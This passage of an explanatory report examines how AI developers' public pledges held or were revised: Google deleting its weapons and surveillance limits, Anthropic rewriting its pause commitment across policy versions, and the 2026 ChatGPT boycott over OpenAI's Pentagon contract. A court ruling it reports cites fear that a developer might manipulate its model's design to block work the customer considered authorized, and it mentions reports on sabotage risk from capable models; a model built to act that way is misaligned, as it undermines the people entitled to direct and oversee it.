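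The common standards do not replace what Google removed, either. The NYU center pointed out that the EU's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws, excludes military applications. The center accepted that Google wants to remain competitive, but said the company still had to justify the change and explain in detail what safeguards it would use instead.

Google's claim about democracies explains why it might want to help an elected government defend itself, but not why it dropped the promise on surveillance. A democracy that respects international norms would lose nothing if Google refused to help violate them. Human Rights Watch's warning of a race to the bottom also applies to the argument about competition, because every developer can make that argument.

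Google's explanation was well suited to limiting damage to its reputation. Google appealed to the good of the country, as the successful excuses in the survey experiments did, instead of saying that it wanted the business. Its critics responded with arguments about human rights, but no critic had much power over Google's revenue.

### Whether the promise bound Google, and what ended it

Google's list lasted six years and eight months. No Google contract to design weapons became public in that time, and Palantir, a data company with many military customers, took over Maven. Nolan reports that the affair left Google wary of defense projects generally. A supporter of voluntary pledges could reasonably say that this one worked for longer than most people would have predicted.

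But the list itself may have had little effect. In the summer of 2018, Google could hardly have taken on another project like Maven even without a list, because the employees who had just defeated Maven were still there. When Google accepted government contracts, it interpreted the list narrowly. Under Project Nimbus, it agreed not to deny its services to particular parts of the Israeli government, which left it little power to enforce its own limits. Breese notes that training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Google's tools for face detection and object tracking were available to Israel's defense ministry. Google has said that the contract is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work. The company had not weakened the wording of its pledge, but it had accepted a contract that many of its staff thought the pledge should have ruled out.

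These two histories show that expected backlash doesn't always keep a company from dropping a pledge, even at a company where a backlash had worked before. Because of the selection problem, they can't show how often pledges hold. They also offer a few clues about why Google dropped its limit when it did.

One possible reason is that Google's staff had lost power. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network they had used to organize. The share of staff who signed protests also fell, which fits this account. Roughly 4,000 people signed the petition in 2018, around 5% of Alphabet's workforce. About 1,000 had signed the letter by early May 2026, around 0.5% of a workforce that had more than doubled. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had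 never heard of the letter or the contract, which suggests that the fall reflects ignorance and fear as well as indifference. But staff lost power gradually, and large layoffs at Google began two years before it deleted the list, so their weakness can explain why Google got away with the change but not why it acted in February 2025.

The change of government fits the date better. Google deleted the list about two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. It was also revising its diversity policies around then, and Pichai said the company had to comply with legal directions on those policies as they evolved. Google had other reasons to want the new administration's goodwill, including two Justice Department antitrust cases against it. No direct evidence shows that any of this prompted the deletion. And OpenAI dropped its ban under President Biden, so a developer can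 abandon a limit on military work without a change of government. The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic in 2026 for refusing its terms may have influenced Google's decision to sign that April, but it came too late to explain the deletion.

Google kept its list while its rivals Microsoft and Amazon held large defense contracts. But by 2025, OpenAI had dropped its own ban and partnered with a weapons maker, without much visible harm to its business. Google's managers could see that a company could delete a military limit and survive, though nobody outside Google knows whether they drew that conclusion. OpenAI's example also gave Google an excuse. In its 2025 post, Google noted that many organizations were developing AI for national security, and in 2026 it described its contract as part of a joint effort.

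Direct financial gain does not explain much of Google's decision. Its Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth at most $200 million in total, less than the $250 million a year Google had expected from Maven and given up. Any larger reward lay in future contracts and good relations with the government. Most likely, the new administration made the old promise more awkward to keep, at a time when Google's staff could no longer make dropping it painful.

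However, Google told the government on February 11, 2026, that it was leaving the $100 million drone-swarm contest, even though its entry had been among the successful ones. Google said it lacked the resources, but Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review was the real reason, Google turned down a project close to weapons a year after deleting its promise to refuse such work. Ten weeks after withdrawing, it signed the classified agreement. It could have defended that agreement even under the 2018 list by arguing that injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model. In both decisions, Google seems to have distinguished between building a custom military system and selling access to a general one, as it had said it would in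 2018 and again in 2025.

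## Revisions of safety policies and the criticism they drew

A pause commitment could hurt a developer far more than a limit on military work, because it restricts the developer itself rather than whom it sells to. Anthropic made its pause commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the commitment with promises that mostly depend on what its competitors do. People who had trusted the old promise argued publicly with the staff who had defended it, so more is known about Anthropic's reasoning than about OpenAI's or Google's.

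### The promise of 2023

The 2023 policy set the pattern for later safety frameworks by tying required safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked out the idea with METR, calls such promises "if-then commitments" in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under these commitments, the developer delays the model if the safeguards are not ready.

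Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources and expertise. It includes defenses against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details as models improved.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes the central sentence of the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. According to GovAI, this first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to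 cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic widened this exception in version 2, from October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if any other leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven of that version's "most notable" changes, but not the wider exception. The revision mattered later because people who missed it still thought the pause commitment held whatever competitors did.

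### Smaller revisions in spring 2025

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's exception did not require its safeguards to stay stronger than the other developer's.

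OpenAI announced the new clause, but its list of changes did not mention that it had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out the omission and accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its safety commitments. His complaint got little attention beyond specialists and technology reporters.

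Anthropic weakened its policy twice that spring. In version 2.1, from March, it dropped a promise to work out the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. The changelog in the policy document records this, but the summary on Anthropic's updates page lists only the additions.

In May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. The company called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the biological threats in question involve large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely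 to happen through a trick that defeats the model's filters than through theft.

Later the same month, Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 protections were in force. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the company had weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic kept the change, and Karnofsky, who by then worked there, later gave a more innocent account. He wrote that staff had never agreed on what the standard required, and that some had always thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders. Both accounts could be true, since a company with an ambiguous standard and an approaching release has a strong incentive to choose the easier reading.

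### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a complete rewrite. The table compares it with version 2.2 and draws partly on GovAI's analysis.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will not train or release it, with an exception if rivals lack equivalent safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
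| Protection against theft by governments | Anthropic's own requirement for later safety levels, though never clearly defined | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No threshold at this level |
| Existing protections against biological and chemical misuse | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
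| Reports on the overall risk from all its models | Not required | Every three to six months |
| Dated public goals for safety work | Not required | Required, but the goals are not binding |

Anthropic promises to delay when it has a clear lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and if Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as ones that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and both require strong evidence about other companies. Neither promise therefore applies if one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic, or if there is serious doubt about what competitors have.

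In a third situation, a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it but does not promise a delay.

GovAI describes the revision as a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if Anthropic is well ahead.

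The new risk reports cover the models Anthropic sells, and also those it uses internally if they pose significant additional risks. Anthropic must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from competitors' models. GovAI considers these changes a real gain in openness, but doubts that they can replace the pause commitment as a deterrent. Releasing a model in breach of a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps attention from regulators. GovAI expects a much weaker reaction if Anthropic publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and then releases the model anyway.

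Anthropic's safety roadmap sets dated goals, which the company says it will try not to make easier simply because it cannot reach them. One goal was to develop an internal method that found ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. A goal can evidently lead a developer to do the work even without a threat to pause if the goal is missed, though Anthropic chose this goal partly because it thought it achievable, and Anthropic itself judged the result.

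### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to. Anthropic said it was responding to readers who had found the wording unclear. The added sentence doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, since it had always been free to pause, but it does show that a company under criticism will adjust its wording when it gives up nothing by doing so.

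Version 3.2 strengthened oversight later that month by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in choosing outside reviewers and letting it request reviews of risk reports.

In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help a team backed by experts. Now it must be able to replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, of whom there may be only a few hundred in the world. That is harder for a model to do, but the new threshold also includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the old one concerned weapons that could do far more. The revision is therefore hard to classify as simply a weakening or a strengthening.

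Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a clearer example of weakening. It changes the definition of a highly capable model, on which both promises to delay depend. In version 3.1, one way to meet the definition was for AI to double the rate of progress compared with what people would achieve without it. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

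Suppose capabilities have been growing by 10 points a year. Other sources of progress then slow, so people alone would manage only 5, but AI's help keeps growth at 10. This counts as a doubling under version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require growth to reach 20. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not indicate. This aim is reasonable, but AI could now contribute half of all progress without triggering the company's remaining promises to pause.

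Version 3.4 also narrowed the group of employees who must receive the full risk reports from everyone with regular security clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Staff who cannot read the full report are less able to object to it. In the same version, Anthropic promised to disclose, in general terms, when it leaves material out of the public reports.

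### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic gave three reasons for the February rewrite: the evidence about danger had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models.

Biological risk illustrates the first of these. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that someone could really make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company had expected that crossing a threshold would alarm governments into acting, but found that it could not say clearly whether it had crossed one.

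On the third point, Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if it stopped developing models while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its influence on safety. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told a journalist that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

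Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and the old exception already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. Mowshowitz points out that the new text also allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a danger threshold. GovAI replies that relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. GovAI thinks the competition problem is real, but that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes nothing else can solve the problem.

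Karnofsky led the work on the new version and took significant responsibility for it. In his view, the main reason for the change was the old policy's faulty design, which he had been pushing to replace since February 2025. He did not think current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he thought it better to change the policy early than just before Anthropic would have had to obey it.

### Critics who thought the policy bound the company

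Much of the criticism concerned what Anthropic's employees had said about the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. Some also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state hackers. Habryka replied that such protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He says nearly everyone he spoke to there dismissed this.

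Habryka's best evidence is a written exchange from 2023 with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy and had defended the approach in an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that he was disappointed in such "exceedingly lazy takes". Among other things, he said Anthropic had promised to define the conditions for stopping after ASL-3 by the time it reached that level, a promise Anthropic dropped in March 2025.

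After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only described the limits set in the text and had never said they would not change. Habryka compared this to a website operator that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, because its privacy policy forbids it, and then uses a clause that lets it rewrite the policy. Mowshowitz sided with Habryka and thought Anthropic had benefited a great deal from the impression its employees gave.

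GovAI also concluded that Anthropic had given the impression that its commitment was binding and had failed to correct that impression. A reader who was told to consult the policy and found a promise to pause there could reasonably conclude that Anthropic meant to keep it, even though the company's right to revise the policy was never secret.

Several of these critics agree that Anthropic should have abandoned the old policy. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable". He thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models, but said that stopping because of the policy would be the wrong way to do it. He still wants people to hold the company to account for breaking its word. Much of the critics' anger is therefore about the broken promise, which makes this a fairly pure example of an audience cost, though among a small group of specialists.

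The critics mainly lost faith in Anthropic's future promises, as Levy and colleagues' survey would predict. Mowshowitz wrote that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He and others also recalled that Anthropic employees had told people in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, those people heard that it had never strictly promised not to. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, said that the scaling policy then became the new reason to trust Anthropic, and now "that too has caved".

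Not all of these people became opponents of Anthropic after losing trust in it. In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called it "a frustrating company" but credited it with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture. Anthropic had also earned goodwill by refusing the Pentagon's terms in the same period as the rewrite, so his later opinion doesn't show how quickly the damage from the rewrite alone faded. He had also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for long at real cost. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of its new advanced models on November 30.

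### The reply that the policy was meant to change

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and Karnofsky says he always expected the first version to change fundamentally. He denies that a voluntary pause was ever the main aim. He had also hoped to push companies to build safeguards, create more agreement about the risks, and let companies try out rules that governments could later make compulsory. METR's original 2023 proposal and the Carnegie Endowment's paper both suggested an exception for developers whose rivals rushed ahead.

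Karnofsky's published record supports this, and Habryka agrees that he was consistent. But Karnofsky didn't work at Anthropic when it wrote the 2023 policy, and his expectations don't show what Anthropic's employees told people. In his replies to critics, Karnofsky said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or of people who had made major decisions because of those promises. It is fair to ask for such accounts, but people who chose a job or withheld criticism because of a private conversation seldom have a record of it.

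The hope for regulation partly came true. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and that the principles behind them informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky thinks no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Hubinger now says his case for the policies always depended on their becoming regulation. He considers that extremely unlikely, so he thinks people should expect less of the policies.

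The pause commitment may have been meant to last only until governments took over. That would help explain why Anthropic dropped it, but it would also reveal a weakness in relying on reputation, because the promise would need to hold longest, and be most expensive to keep, if governments failed to act.

### Whether a hard line distorts a company's judgment

Karnofsky also argued that the pause commitment made it harder for Anthropic to assess its own models honestly. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next major thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required safeguards that Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build in time, so declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have meant a pause, possibly for years. He said he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the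 safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

The argument applies to any pledge where the developer decides whether the condition for acting has been met. Suppose Corvane has promised to pause if a model passes a danger threshold, and its test results are ambiguous. Pausing would cost $500 million, and openly dropping the pledge would cost $300 million in lost business. Corvane could also declare that the model falls just short of the threshold. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone proves this wrong, and the resulting scandal would cost $900 million, the expected cost is $90 million. If Corvane cared only about money, it would make the declaration.

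Greater public anger about dropped pledges would not alone make Corvane pause. Even if openly dropping the pledge cost $600 million, the convenient declaration would still be by far the cheapest choice. If outside experts could also check the tests, raising the chance of exposure to 60 percent, the declaration would cost $540 million on average, and Corvane would pause. With the same experts but the original $300 million penalty, it would drop the pledge openly. In this example, reputation makes Corvane pause only if outsiders can check its findings and also punish it heavily for openly dropping the pledge.

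Anthropic's records partly support the argument. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a judgment is that subjective, a company's interests can influence it without anyone lying. Crossing this threshold would not have required Anthropic to pause, only to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, so that it would not have to rely on the assessment alone.

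The best evidence on the other side is from May 2025, when Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its new model even though it was unsure whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons. The company could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

These episodes are compatible if the pressure depends on how much a company would lose by finding that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards were feasible at reasonable cost, so the company could accept the consequences of a cautious finding. A finding that stopped it from training models for years would have been harder to accept. The May 2025 change to the security standard suggests that a company under this kind of pressure can also adjust the required safeguards instead of its finding about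 the model.

Karnofsky's testimony has limits because he was defending a change he had led, and the claim that the old policy distorted judgment was one of his main arguments for it. But it was also an awkward admission to make about his own employer, because it invites people to doubt the company's past assessments.

If he is right, Anthropic should have become more willing to report bad news once the threat of a pause was gone. Outside reviewers with access to the unredacted risk reports could check this by comparing Anthropic's judgments before and after February 2026. The later revisions suggest that some pressure remained. Anthropic has since rewritten its definition of a highly capable model twice, and the second rewrite made the definition harder to meet. Anthropic says the idea has been hard to define, and the wording looks like an honest attempt, but the company still both writes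 the definition and decides whether its models meet it.

Independent review would address the distortion more directly than a softer promise would. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version. Karnofsky says this is because outside review is still experimental and suitable reviewers may be scarce. Anthropic has been running trial reviews anyway, and the Trust can now request them.

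Karnofsky's account, a rare inside view, also provides some of the best evidence that pledges can restrain a company. Employees would not have felt pressure to misjudge a model if they could have ignored the promise. He reports that they treated the old policy as very hard to change, and that replacing it took a year of effort. Some of that year presumably went into drafting and internal argument, so its length does not show how much the company feared a backlash. He also believes that Anthropic built much stronger defenses against misuse than it would have without the policy, because everyone knew that the company had publicly promised them.

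### Whether explaining a change makes it cheaper

A developer that announces a weakening makes sure that people notice it, but it also gets to explain itself. In the terms used earlier, announcing raises q, the chance that audiences notice, to one, and may reduce L, the initial rate of loss. If anger fades equally fast either way, announcing is the cheaper choice when

L(announced) < q(quiet) × L(quiet)

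For a closely watched AI developer, the probability q that a quiet revision is noticed might be 0.9. Explaining the revision is then better than making it quietly if the explanation reduces the loss by more than 10 percent. For a company as little watched as those that missed their climate targets, the reduction would have to be about 97 percent. A closely watched developer therefore has much more reason to be open than an obscure one.

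There is some evidence that explanations reduce the loss of reputation among experts. GovAI's analysts reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first, but became more positive after studying it. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considered more honest than silently breaking the commitment later or changing the policy just before a release. But he still criticized the company in print, writing that admitting a broken promise "does not mean you don't face the consequences".

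The wider public mostly saw headlines, so a long explanation of the change would have had little effect on its opinion. Mowshowitz reports that almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as walking back its central safety promise, and cites *The Wall Street Journal*'s "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments".

It is unclear from these cases whether announcing a weakening draws more criticism than making it quietly. Anthropic's announced rewrite drew much more criticism than its footnote in May 2025, but the rewrite also removed far more. A fairer comparison would need two similar weakenings, one announced and one quiet, and these cases include no such pair.

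Anthropic was also less open than its reputation for explaining itself suggests. Its February announcement describes the new structure and the reasons for it in detail but never mentions pausing, though the new policy's introduction does say that the company can no longer commit to the strongest safeguards on its own. The changelog entry calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Anthropic's page of updates has no marked-up comparison for version 3.0. Karnofsky plainly identified the end of the implied promise to pause as the biggest change, but he was writing in a personal capacity.

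GovAI was also concerned that other companies might use the announcement as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Many had modeled those frameworks on Anthropic's and could copy the weaker commitments without copying the risk reports. An unannounced revision gives rivals less of an excuse, at least until someone notices it.

Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that any loosening is dishonorable. He wrote that if he had known how people would react to changes in the policy, he would have pushed for a very different and far less ambitious first version. Fear of criticism would then have weakened the pledge before the company published it.

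## The 2026 ChatGPT boycott over the Pentagon contract

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic replaced its pause commitment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about two limits in the company's contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Hegseth had told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He now gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

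Anthropic refused on Thursday, February 26. Amodei argued that AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. On Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

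Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the contract at up to $200 million. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position before signing, and some users accused him of opportunism.

Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread across Reddit and X, along with instructions for deleting an account and moving to Claude. One Reddit post received 30,000 upvotes. The Instagram account of QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to leave ChatGPT, gained about 10,000 followers, its operator told Axios (*Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*). By its own counts, QuitGPT has had between 1.5 million and 2.5 million participants, but these may include people who never cancelled a subscription.

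Some protesters also objected to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made to a group supporting Trump. The United States attacked Iran that Saturday, which made it a bad time for a company to announce military work.

On Monday, March 2, Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said he had been trying to calm the dispute, but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He admitted to a mistake in timing and presentation but defended the deal itself. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had changed the terms.

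### What OpenAI amended

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses as they stood before and after the change. "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.

The original contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with several existing laws and orders. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), this wording would have left the Pentagon free to analyze location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from data brokers. Under the new text, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information.

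OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement.

OpenAI did not announce any change to the clause on weapons, which bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the clause does not forbid anything. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood in 2026, so a later change in the law would not loosen it.

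The surveillance clause is stronger than before but still has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that an agency calls incidental, and the ban still begins with "consistent with applicable laws". The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's muddled messages during the week had only raised more questions about how far it would go for the government. The two sides had not formally signed the change when Altman announced it.

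OpenAI said it had not given up any of the limits Anthropic had defended. It listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic had insisted on the first two. OpenAI argued that its safeguards were better than those in Anthropic's earlier contract because it would run the models in its own cloud, keep its own safety filters, and involve staff with security clearances. Users therefore had to judge between a company that had a contract and one that had been punished, though both claimed almost the same limits.

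### The supply chain label in court

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic brought two cases because he had relied on two statutes that send appeals to different courts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. In both, Anthropic argued that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its views on AI safety, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026).

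Anthropic won in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and permanently barred their enforcement on August 27, CBS News reported. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and that Hegseth's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). Her ruling also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

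Anthropic did worse in Washington. In April, the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, although the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. At the hearing in May, the government defended the label while it was also working out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, against cyber threats. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described the two efforts as awkward to combine.

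On September 25, the Washington court upheld the supply chain risk designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and with Pentagon contractors on work for other customers.

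Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

### What the app data show

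The most widely quoted figures on the boycott come from Sensor Tower, a market research firm that estimates app use. Lee (2026) published them in the first week of March in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Most are day-to-day changes, which can make a small number look large.

| Figure for ChatGPT in the US | Compared with | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls up 295% on Saturday, February 28 | The day before | Nearly four times Friday's number |
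| Uninstalls up 200% from February 28 to March 3 | Daily average of the previous 30 days | Eight ordinary days' worth of extra uninstalls |
| Downloads down 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday | The day before | 6% below Thursday's level, because they had risen 14% on Friday |
| One-star reviews up 775% on Saturday | The day before | From roughly 50 reviews to roughly 430 |
| Daily users down 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday | The day before | 2% below the previous week |

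Sensor Tower compared Saturday's 295% jump in uninstalls with a usual daily change of 9%. The 9% figure mostly reflects noise in the data, and Saturday's jump was far outside that noise. It is not a steady growth rate, which would multiply uninstalls thirteenfold in a month. Daily percentage changes average above zero even when a number only fluctuates. If uninstalls double on Monday and halve on Tuesday, the two changes average plus 25%, though the number is back where it started.

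The four-day comparison is more useful. For four days, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at three times the normal rate, which amounts to twelve days' worth of deletions. Sensor Tower did not publish the underlying numbers, but if one American user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day, the eight extra days' worth of deletions would equal 0.8% of American users.

ChatGPT received just over 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday, up 480% from Sunday. Sunday's total was double Saturday's, and Saturday's was 775% above Friday's, so Friday's must have been about 50. QuitGPT's highest claim was 2.5 million participants, less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users at the time.

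Most of the fall in daily users was the usual weekend lull, since ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users than the previous week. Lee also reports a 17% fall in American visits to ChatGPT's website, but this compares a Sunday with the Monday before, when more people would have been at work.

Claude's downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days, and its app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Its in-app subscription revenue rose 60% over the same two days. However, the ranking reflects recent downloads, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Even if Claude had doubled its mobile audience that weekend, and every new user had deleted ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own mobile audience.

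### The following months

People kept uninstalling ChatGPT at a high rate for several weeks. Uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Some of that increase came from growth, because the app had about 62% more monthly users than a year before. Uninstalls per user were about 3.2 times the previous year's level in March and 1.4 times in April, so the excess over the previous year shrank by four-fifths in a month.

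That is the rate at which new departures subsided. It does not give d, the rate at which lost business returns.

ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot app market also fell. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put it at 45.3% in January and 38.1% in April, while Claude's share rose from 1.5% to 13.1% and Google Gemini's stayed at around 25%. If these are shares of daily users and the market was about as large in January as in February, ChatGPT lost roughly 13% of its daily American app users in three months, from all causes.

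Many of Claude's new users kept ChatGPT. Americans who had ChatGPT and installed Claude in the first quarter spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later, according to Sensor Tower data that Varghese reported for Reuters in June. Boycotters would have stopped using ChatGPT entirely, so most of these people seem to have been trying a second chatbot.

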